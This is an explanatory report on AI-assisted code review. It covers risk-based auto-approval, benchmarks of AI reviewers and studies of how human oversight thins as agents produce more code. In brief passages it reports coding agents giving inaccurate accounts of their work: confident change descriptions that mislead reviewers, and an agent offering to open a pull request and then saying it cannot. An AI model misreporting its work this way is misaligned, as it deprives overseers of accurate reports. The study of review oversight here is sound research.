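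A small field study found that developers' preferences also depend on the code change. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, interviewed seven staff at the Swedish company WirelessCar, then had ten people review two real pull requests each. For one, an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini model gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they started, while for the other it only answered their questions. The assistant could search the code, the pull request and the ticket that prompted it.

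Most participants preferred to have the AI review first, especially for large, unfamiliar or low-risk changes. Some wanted to lead the review themselves when they knew the code well or the change was critical. One worried that they might focus on the AI's suggestions and miss other problems, and proposed looking for problems themselves before asking the AI for more.

The study supports varying the process, but it recorded people's preferences, not how many faults they found. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues' results also point to a risk, because reviewers benefit most from the AI's summary when a change is large and the code is unfamiliar, which is also when they are least able to tell if the summary is wrong.

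### Five changes at the shop

Under a risk-based system, the shop might handle five changes like this:

| Change | What could go wrong | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Update the package that formats dates | A broken or malicious release | Tests and a security scan, then an automatic merge |
| Split a long checkout function in two | An accidental change in behavior | Tests, AI review and a spot check by a person |
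| Add a sales chart to an internal dashboard | A few colleagues see wrong figures | Tests and AI review; the author compares the chart with known figures |
| Change one line of the free-delivery rule | Thousands of customers pay the wrong amount | Tests and AI review; someone who knows the policy reads the criteria and the diff |
| Rewrite the login system | Attackers take over accounts | Design review before coding, then tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check, a full reading by the code's owner and a gradual release |

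Monperrus, Jain and Osmani would probably let machines handle most of the package update and send the login rewrite to a person. They disagree about the delivery rule. Monperrus says agents can approve bug fixes unless they notice that a requirement is missing. Jain would have a person agree on what should happen to orders with coupons, then leave the code unread if it passed. Osmani and Danjou would have a person read the line because it affects what customers pay.

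Jain's method works well here if somebody thinks of coupons in advance. If nobody does, reading the diff gives a reviewer another chance to notice the problem. For a one-line change, the shop should do both. The choice is harder for a new 5,000-line pricing system, where the reviewer should probably spend more time on the criteria than on the code.

### Risk-based review in practice

Meta has used risk-based review on a very large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR. It excludes sensitive code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law, and uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a change will cause an incident. A language model then reads the change and can approve it only if it classifies every part as safe with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Changes that fail any step go to a person.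 By default, only the safest 5 percent of human-written changes qualify, while some automated sources with good records can use a limit of 50 percent.

At Meta, RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted (undone) a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These rates show that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble. Because RADAR received the easier changes, the comparison can't establish whether it reviews better than people.

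Vercel, a web hosting company, published a closer comparison in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A language model labels each change high or low risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones. Developers later reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. That difference could easily be chance, and developers may have requested review for the changes they were less sure about, but human review did not visibly reduce reverts in this group.

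### When the sorting is wrong

Deciding that a change is low-risk is a kind of review, and it can fail in the same ways. Sorting changes by the size of the diff can overstate or understate the risk. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, an account of AI approval at the backup company Rewind, gives the example of a 12-line change that adds an index to a database table with 50 million rows. That change could lock the table and take the service down, while a 3,000-line file that a program generated might be harmless.

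Ease of review is a poor guide too. Osmani recommends a tool from *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), which uses signals such as file types and the size of a change to predict how much work a review will take. The prediction helps with planning, but a dangerous one-line change could look easy to review.

Even a good risk score misses many harmful changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's score flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes would include 30 of them and the other 9,000 would include 20. An unflagged change would be much safer than a flagged one, with a risk of 1 in 450 instead of 1 in 33, but 40 percent of the incidents would still come from unflagged changes. This is a good reason for Meta to let RADAR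 approve only some of them.

One remedy is to add fixed rules that the AI can't override. At Rewind, AI proposed a list of sensitive files for each project, and people corrected the lists. Changes to login code, passwords or encryption always need human review. North reports that a person must merge any change an agent wrote, even if the AI reviewer has approved it. Such rules would catch the login rewrite, but would catch the delivery rule only if somebody had listed pricing as sensitive.

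A team can also have AI review every change in full and assess the risk afterwards. Rewind bases its risk grade on the findings of a group of specialist AI reviewers. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a problem that a full review caught. An agent testing old changes flagged one line of new text on the site. The engineers assumed the agent was wrong, but the text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Most systems that sort changes by risk before review would have put this one in the lowest tier.

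Developers can also tune the system to label a change high-risk when in doubt, since an unnecessary review does less harm than a missed danger. Vercel tuned its model this way, and the model labels 92 percent of security changes high-risk. Some of the other 8 percent may be harmless, but any that are dangerous could merge without human review unless a fixed rule stops them.

People could read a random sample of the changes that machines approved, and Osmani recommends spot checks of this kind. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1 in 100 low-risk changes has a serious fault, a sample of 50 has only about a 40 percent chance of including one, and the reader might still miss it.

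Supporters add that human review fails too. In Vercel's trial, the only rollback tied to an incident involved a change that the AI had labeled high-risk and a person had then approved. Intercom notes that people had approved all the product changes behind its past outages. This is weaker evidence, because it would be true of any company where people used to approve every change.

The last safeguard is to make mistakes easy to undo, by releasing a change to a few customers first and reverting it if something goes wrong. The shop could restore its old delivery rule in minutes, though it would still have to find and refund the customers it had overcharged. Restoring the coupon log would fix less, because the shop might never be able to reconstruct the missing records.

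## Whether people or machines catch the faults that matter

Counting how often developers undo a merged change, as Meta and Vercel did, captures only faults that somebody has noticed. A better comparison would give people and machines the same changes, containing known faults, and count how many each finds. Researchers now run such tests on AI reviewers fairly often, but rarely on people. The largest comparison of the two relies instead on reviewers' comments and developers' responses to them.

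### Comments in 300 open-source projects

For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 inline conversations from GitHub. An inline conversation is a thread of comments attached to one block of changed code. The data run from 2022 to November 2025, and AI agents had reviewed at least 100 pull requests in every project. The researchers sorted the conversations by who wrote the code and who commented first:

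| First reviewer | Human-written code | Agent-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 116,874 | 6,519 |
| AI agent | 154,469 | 928 |

Most of the AI reviews were therefore of people's code. In 872 of the 928 conversations (94 percent) where an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, the agent had written the code itself. Only 56 conversations had one agent reviewing another's work, the arrangement Monperrus recommends. These data are not enough to determine whether that arrangement works.

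More than 95 percent of AI agents' opening comments proposed an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. People wrote about improvements roughly half the time, but they also often asked for clarification, in 31 percent of their opening comments on human-written code and 17 percent on agent-written code. One reviewer, for example, asked why a change removed a fake login credential from a test. AI agents seldom asked questions. In 87.7 percent of their comments on human-written code, they named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31.3 percent for people.

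The agents' way of commenting suits a fault visible in the code, such as a wrong comparison. It is less suited to the shop's discount problem, where the useful comment is a question about what the shop wants. The products also differ: 99 percent of the comments from Cursor's reviewer were about defects, compared with only 20 percent of Claude Code's.

About 85 percent of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply. Human reviewers' conversations were 11.8 percent longer for agent-written code than for human-written code, partly because the coding agent replied. In one 16-turn thread, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then replied that it couldn't.

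### Why adoption doesn't measure correctness

Zhong and colleagues also checked how many suggestions of ready-made replacement code reached the merged version, and how the code changed as a result:

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted, among suggestions about defects | 53.7% of 616 | 16.7% of 33,019 |
| Adopted, among suggestions for other improvements | 59.2% of 20,166 | 16.8% of 53,501 |
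| Average change in lines of code per adopted suggestion | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Average change in total complexity per adopted suggestion | −0.063 | +0.044 |

Developers adopted about 14,600 suggestions from AI agents and 14,500 from people, but they had to deal with more than three times as many from the agents, whose adoption rate was therefore much lower. Roughly 5,500 of the adopted agent suggestions addressed defects, compared with about 330 of those from people. The second figure leaves out most of the defects people found, because they often describe a bug in words and leave the code's author to write the fix.

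A rejected suggestion may still have identified a real fault. The researchers examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7 percent of cases and unnecessary in 16.4 percent. But in 24 percent the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in another 11.2 percent the developer claimed to have fixed it, though the researchers found no matching commit. So perhaps a third of these suggestions identified something worth fixing but still counted as unsuccessful. The sample leaves out the many suggestions that nobody answered, which may have been better or worse.

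Adoption also depends on the reviewer's authority. A contributor who ignores a maintainer's suggestion may never get the change merged, whereas ignoring a bot usually has no consequences. This difference could account for part of the gap between 56.5 and 16.6 percent.

The effects on the code were small. Adopted AI suggestions added about one line for every four suggestions, and people's added one for every eleven or twelve. Complexity was measured by counting the separate paths through the code, so it rises when someone adds an `if`. Zhong and colleagues warn that AI suggestions may make code harder to maintain, but the figures could also reflect the purpose of the suggestions. More than a third of the AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with about 2 percent of people's, and a fix for a missing check normally adds a line and a branch. It would be fairer to compare fixes for the same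 kind of defect.

All of the AI comments date from 2025 or earlier, and some comments posted from human accounts may have been pasted from an AI. The adoption rates fairly describe how open-source developers treated AI reviewers in 2025, but they are poor evidence of how often today's AI reviewers are right.

### How well people judge a proposed fix

Developers also adopt wrong suggestions. In an experiment with 385 developers, complex code made this more likely, while labeling a suggestion as an AI's had no clear effect (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, cited by Rahman and colleagues).

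The researchers used both correct and incorrect revisions and counted wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections. They found no evidence that the label mattered more for complex code, but the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Two smaller experiments that Rahman and colleagues summarize did find an effect of authorship labels. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, though the machine was an automated repair tool that predated language models. In the other, 28 students who knew that a language model had written some code put more effort into certain checks and repaired the code better. The difference may lie in the task, since people repairing code can act on their suspicion, but people deciding whether to accept it can do so in seconds whether or not they are suspicious.

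The result about complexity seems more important than the one about labels, because a team might most want a person to make the final check when the code is complicated. The result is about people, so it still applies as models improve, although better models could make such mistakes rarer by suggesting fewer wrong revisions.

Showing reviewers an AI's comments doesn't necessarily help them find serious faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew the developers' attention to different parts of the code, and the developers reported more minor issues. But they found no more severe issues, saved no time and felt no more confident. This is the anchoring that one of the WirelessCar participants worried about. A stronger model would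 flag more serious faults, and developers who follow its comments would then find more of them, but it would not obviously help them find the faults it misses.

### Tests with known bugs

Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark, CRBugBench, to test whether AI could review code without people. Its public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, split about equally into two groups. In one group, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other, the bug got through review, somebody reported it later, and the researchers traced it to the pull request that introduced it.

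The AI reviewer gets the project as it stood at the time and can search it and run code, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It ranks its findings by severity, and is credited with catching the known bug if at least two of three AI judges decide that the bug is among its top five findings. The researchers checked 40 of the judges' decisions themselves and almost always agreed with them.

| Model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people missed | Average cost per review |
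|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Opus 5 caught 71.9 percent of all the bugs, up from 47.7 percent for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. The middle columns are more informative than the total. Human reviewers had let every bug in the second group through, and Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of them for about $3 a review. But it missed a fifth of the bugs that a human reviewer had pointed out.

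The benchmark measures only recall. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and the researchers didn't determine how many of the findings that didn't match a known bug were false alarms. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has discovered. The models may also have seen some of these well-known projects, or even the later fixes, in training.

The researchers could rule out that last problem for another 800 tasks, which came from two very large private repositories at one company. Scores on these tasks were as much as 25.5 percent lower. Only 22.8 percent of the private bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1 percent of the public ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The rest may have occurred because the models lacked knowledge of the company's systems that they had no way to learn. An AI reviewer will probably do worse on a company's private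 code than its score on open-source code suggests.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects, all missed by the original reviewers. The best systems found only about a third. That looks like a much worse result, but those systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 mini did about as well on the missed bugs in CRBugBench, finding 33.4 percent there and 33.7 percent in CR-Bench-v2. Such a close match is partly luck, because the two tests used different software around the model. Still, the missed bugs in the two benchmarks seem similarly hard to find, and the main difference is that CRBugBench included newer models.

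A figure from a 2025 model is a poor guide to how many bugs a current AI reviewer misses. The best score on the bugs that people missed is now almost double GPT-5 mini's, and models newer than Opus 5 have since come out. Claims about what AI reviewers find difficult may stay true for longer. The newer models in CRBugBench also improved on the private repositories, but they still did worse there than on public code.

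*CR-Bench-v2* also shows why a team shouldn't choose a reviewer by how sensible its comments look, since a reviewer can make reasonable comments about other things and still miss the bug. AI judges rated 78 percent of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known bugs. With self-criticism built into the process, GPT-5.2 found a larger share of the high-severity bugs (45.8 percent) than of the medium-severity ones (27 percent).

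In both benchmarks, the AI reviewer sees the change once. A real review can go through several rounds, and a correction may fix one bug and add another. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduces a benchmark for multi-round review, where a reviewer has to find defects and track which ones the author has fixed. The two existing review tools in the test had consistently low recall. One was PR-Agent, the program behind Beko's reviewer.

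### How AI reviewers miss a bug

AI reviewers usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. The six large models in CRBugBench opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of their reviews, reported something about that file in 80.2 percent, and identified the bug in 56.2 percent. Opus 5 did better, reporting something about the file in 91.9 percent of its reviews and identifying the bug in 75 percent. Better search tools would therefore help with only a small share of the failures, unless the information a reviewer needs to recognize the bug is in a different file.

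The models read and searched far more than they ran code, which accounted for about 8 percent of their steps. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this helped it catch a few bugs that the other models missed. In one task, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on them, and found that it handled only two of nine livestream pages correctly.

Sometimes the author's words misled the reviewers. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the author stated in the description and in a code comment what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

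This is a particular danger with coding agents, which write confident descriptions of everything they do. If the agent had described its delivery change as "apply the $50 threshold to the total after discounts", an AI reviewer would find that the code matched the description. A careful reviewer should compare the change with the customer's original complaint before reading the agent's description.

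Yang and colleagues also calculated how each condition affected the odds of catching a bug, holding the others constant. The odds were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the diff and nearly twice as high if it was severe. They were lower for large changes, for changes that mixed several kinds of file, and for changes meant to fix another bug. The researchers suggest that a reviewer of a bug fix concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break, a pattern that the shop's delivery change fits.

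People were better than AI reviewers at noticing problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at noticing severe bugs and bugs that make a program unreliable. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers collected the bugs. When a human reviewer misses a minor bug, users may never report it, but they will probably report a severe one, which then enters the benchmark as a bug that people missed. That would make people look worse at catching severe bugs than they are.

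### Faults that get past both

Shared misses limit a person and a machine working together, just as they limit two agents. Suppose 100 changes each contain one fault. A person reading them all would miss 40, and a machine would miss 25. The number that both miss depends on how those misses overlap:

| Overlap | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The machine catches everything the person misses | 0 | 100 |
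| The misses are independent | 10 | 90 |
| Everything the machine misses, the person misses too | 25 | 75 |

In the independent case, the machine misses a quarter of the faults whether or not the person caught them, so it misses 10 of the 40 that the person missed. In the last row, the person adds nothing, because the machine alone would also have caught 75. Whether the two reviewers make an excellent team or the person's time is wasted can't be judged from their individual scores.

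CRBugBench gives some idea of how much human and machine misses overlap. Opus 5 missed 20.4 percent of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8 percent of those that people had missed. The two rates would be the same if the misses were independent, so some bugs are hard for both. At those rates, the machine in the example would miss about 27 of the 100 faults, and 14 would get past both reviewers, which is closer to the independent case than to the worst case.

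Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs in the benchmark. This assumes that people catch exactly half, a share that comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, not from a measurement of human recall. The bugs people caught and the bugs they missed also came from different sources, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups. The overlap is therefore a rough estimate, but Opus 5 does seem to find many bugs that people miss and to miss some that people find.

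The calculation also assumes that the person reviews independently of the AI. If they read the AI's findings first and only check those, they find nothing new, and the number of missed faults rises from 14 to about 27. The expert developers who received AI comments may have partly done this. For an important change, the person can avoid the problem by reviewing before reading the AI's findings, as the WirelessCar participant proposed, though this duplicates some effort. For a routine change, it probably isn't worth the time.

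### Reviewers built on the same model

Shared misses seem most likely when the agent that wrote the code also reviews it. Suppose 20 of the 100 faults come from misunderstanding the request, like the subtraction of discounts, and the other 80 are slips such as a wrong variable. An independent reviewer that catches 75 percent of each kind would find 75 faults. If the agent that wrote the code also catches 75 percent of the slips but repeats every misunderstanding, it would find 60.

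Those numbers are invented, and real measurements are scarce. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest. It used 30 pieces of AI-written material with 150 planted errors. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted the errors. Opus 4.6 then reviewed its own work in a fresh session and found 56 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the same instructions, found 64. The two models' reviews together found 85, compared with 64 for two reviews by Opus 4.6.

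Adding a review by a second model therefore helped more than repeating the first model's review. But the pair would have found about 96 errors if their misses had been independent, so the two models tended to miss some of the same errors. The benefit may also have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from using two different models. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, 76 compared with 82, and the difference could be due to chance.

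On code alone, the results were reversed. Opus 4.6 scored 40.7 percent on its own code by a combined measure of precision and recall, while GPT-5.4 scored 29.8 percent, or 37.2 percent when it could also see the original request. Across all the material, Opus 4.6 did about as well reviewing in the same conversation as in a fresh session. This is weak evidence against dismissing same-agent review. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, all of the material was in Korean, and simple software matched the findings to the errors by line number and keyword. Song couldn't verify some of the session records. The errors were also planted, so they differ from an agent's own misunderstandings. When an agent subtracts discounts because it misunderstood the task, the code matches its reading of the task, whereas a planted error contradicts what the model would normally write.

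Song also cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a four-choice question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made errors that were more alike. If that also applies to code review, better models will miss fewer faults but will more often miss the same ones, and a second AI reviewer will catch fewer additional faults than its own score suggests.

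Yang and colleagues compared several ways of getting more out of GPT-5.6 Sol. These are their average results for the two groups of bugs:

| Setup | Bugs caught | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 57% | $1.77 |
| Three copies, with their findings merged | 61% | $6.31 |
| Three different models, with their findings merged | 60% | $6.24 |
| One reviewer, told to be more comprehensive | 63% | $1.59 |

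Three different models did no better than three copies of one model, and revising the instructions beat both at a quarter of the price. The revised instructions made almost no difference with Opus 5, apparently because that model was already more thorough. However, GitHub's test of its own product found that combining two companies' models improved results by about five percentage points. Using a second model is reasonable for a login system or a payment rule, but the evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that two models are independent.

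A human reviewer differs more from the AI that produced the work than a second model does. But the benchmarks include only bugs that a reviewer could in principle recognize from the available material, so none of them tests for faults that only outside knowledge would reveal, such as deleting coupons that the support team needs.

### Patches that pass the tests

People can also judge an agent's work as a whole, the way they would before merging it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four experienced developers to review 296 AI-written changes this way. The developers maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The benchmark gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their solutions.

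METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-generated changes that passed the tests. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges, so the researchers mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, as LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* describes. The estimate of one half accounts for the maintainers' verdicts on those changes.

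The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was poor, some because they broke other parts of the project, and some because they failed at their main task, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. The tests had missed the last two kinds of fault. These faults are a problem for any system that merges a change because it passes, including Jain's, unless people have written much better acceptance criteria than these projects' tests. A team that never intends to read the code may not mind if it is poor.

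The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and today's would probably do better. Unlike human contributors, they also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' objections, so METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer may close more slowly than test scores suggest, though METR considers its evidence for this weaker.

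No AI reviewer examined the same changes, so the maintainers' verdicts don't show that only a person could have found these faults. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test of a fully automated process in which one agent wrote the code, a second reviewed it and a third corrected it. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the average score didn't change significantly. As the title indicates, corrections can also damage correct code. Bond and Ketkar feared this would happen when agents act on a reviewer's comments.

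However, Imbue measured the result with the benchmark's tests, and METR's maintainers found many faults that such tests miss. The review may have improved the code in ways the score didn't reflect. To find out, researchers could have a current AI reviewer and a separate agent correct half of an agent's changes, then ask maintainers to judge all the changes without knowing which had been corrected.

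## Whether people can keep up with the volume

When agents produce changes faster than people can read them, a team can let changes wait, spend more hours on review, read each change less carefully, or merge some unread. Companies and open-source projects have done all four.

### Longer waits at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied records from more than 700 software companies, covering 2021 to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, and included 300 million events such as commits and pull requests. Companies adopted coding agents at different times. Chen and Stratton used those differences to separate the effect of adoption from general trends, as TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains. They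 found these changes after adoption:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Completed tasks and features | No statistically significant change |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

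*AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that the average time to merge rose from 7.03 days before to 10.48 days after. This is a 49 percent increase, which a list in the article mislabels as the rise in comments. The averages include days when nobody was looking at the change, so they measure how long authors waited rather than how hard reviewers worked.

More pull requests and longer waits together make the queue much longer. In a steady flow, the average number of open pull requests equals the number opened per day times the average number of days each stays open. A company that used to open 10 a day would have had about 70 open at any time, and after both increases it would have about 129. Open changes can also interfere with each other. A developer interviewed by Murphy-Hill and colleagues described a team with several interdependent pull requests open at once,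 so that nobody could tell what merging one would do.

Reviewers at these companies sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests, so they seem to have been checking the agents' work. The 35 percent increase in comments is harder to interpret because it may include comments by AI reviewers, which made up about 23 percent of all review comments by March 2026. If it does, people may have been writing hardly more comments per pull request than before.

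Jellyfish itself has published results that seem to conflict with this. In an analysis with OpenAI, it estimated that the median time to complete a pull request falls from 16.7 to 12.7 hours as a company goes from no AI use to daily use. A few changes that stay open for weeks can raise an average considerably but barely affect the median, so ordinary changes may move faster while difficult ones wait longer. The Jellyfish analysis also covered AI coding tools in general and shows only a correlation, so Chen and Stratton's comparison is better evidence about agents.

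According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton think better AI code could remove much of the bottleneck. Their data ended in March, and agents have improved since then. But a reviewer who has no other reason to trust the code must still read it to find out whether it is good. Better code will first reduce the time spent on corrections, and will reduce reading time only when teams feel safe reading less.

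### Much more code and slightly more software

A study of individual developers found a similar gap between code written and software released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made 180 percent more commits and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases.

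Agents that work alongside the developer had the most uneven effect, increasing lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. If these figures are accurate, a team reading every line would read about seven times as much code for each release as before.

Demirer and colleagues summarize the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is close to zero, extra code achieves very little without extra human work. They estimate it at 0.25. For a single stage of production in which code and human work have equal weight, an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the formula is:

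*software = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If code and human work both start at 1, the amount of software is also 1. With human work unchanged, doubling the code raises the amount of software to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Doubling both inputs would double the amount of software.

In the model, review is one of several human steps, such as preparing a release, that hold back the final product. Demirer and colleagues infer this bottleneck from the shrinking effects and did not time any reviewers. The effects may also shrink because developers put more changes into each release than they used to, or start more experiments that they never intend to publish. The study is good evidence that something after coding limits output, but weaker evidence that it is review.

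### What one company stopped reading

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at review itself, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

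The company roughly reached the goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Those percentages understate how much the company stopped reading, because the total was also growing. This table applies them to every 100 pull requests that the company used to produce:

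| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the share they commented on fell by almost half, and the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but it seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as many changes just as carefully and had nothing more to say.

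This did not obviously hurt the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The old silent approvals may never have caught much, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The researchers describe the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That limited claim is fair, because their measures would miss code that works now but will be hard to change later.

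Review also remained slow where people still did it. Pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They received 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of correction. The company's target counted only merges, so it reflected the faster output but none of these changes in review. An engineer at the company that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied described the same pressure from the reviewer's side: "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

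### How many agent changes people review

Open-source projects have no such target, but many of them show little visible human review either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review on 61.4 percent. Of those with a review, 58.8 percent had only AI reviewers, 10.1 percent only people, and 31.1 percent both. (The paper's text misprints the last figure as 40.34 percent, but its table is right.) People therefore visibly reviewed about 16 percent of all the pull requests.

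That number is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers had to count silent approvals as no review. The same method would have given the company in the previous study a human review rate of only 39 percent of pull requests at the start, when the real rate was 89 percent.

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people participated in the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 30.1 percent and 30.8 percent respectively. But about 26 percent of human comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on the human-written ones. A developer who gives such an instruction may have studied the code or may only have seen that a check failed.

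Agarwal and colleagues found that the rate of unreviewed agent changes on GitHub had fallen to about the human rate by early 2026. This suggests that open-source developers became more careful after an early period of merging agents' work unchecked.

But the meaning of "human review" can reverse a comparison of this kind. Suppose a project has 100 agent-written changes and 100 human-written ones:

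| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer responsible reviewed it | 45 | 75 |
| Only the developer who ran the agent reviewed it | 40 | – |
| Nobody reviewed it | 15 | 25 |

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, whether people review more of the agent's changes or more of the human-written ones depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. In an invented example, if that developer counts as a reviewer, people reviewed 85 of the agent's changes and 75 of the human-written ones. If the developer counts as the author, the agent's changes had only 45 independent reviews. The developer who made the request may be the best reader for catching a misread request, but the project needs independent reviews to catch a mistake in the request itself.

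Agarwal and colleagues also contrast their result with a study by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers became more lenient over time, approving more and commenting less. They treat the two findings as disagreeing about whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker, but both could be true. A project might start requiring human approval for every agent change, which would raise the share of changes reviewed, while each reviewer gradually approves changes more readily. A rising share of reviewed changes therefore does not by itself show that people are keeping up.

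### How reviewers lose attention

Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked reviewers directly, first in interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads and then in their survey in July and August 2026. Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared review then and now:

| Since AI-assisted coding began | More, or agree | Less, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
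| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20% | 47% |
| Feeling mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |

Only about 9 percent of those invited gave usable answers, and people with strong complaints may have been more likely to respond. Some answers were positive, though, with more respondents saying that authors had become better at addressing their comments than saying they had become worse.

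A heavy review load reduces attention by leaving less time for each change and making people tired. Fifty-three percent said they had less patience and focus for review than before, while 19 percent disagreed. One interviewee had been asked to stay in full control of the code but found they could no longer read it line by line.

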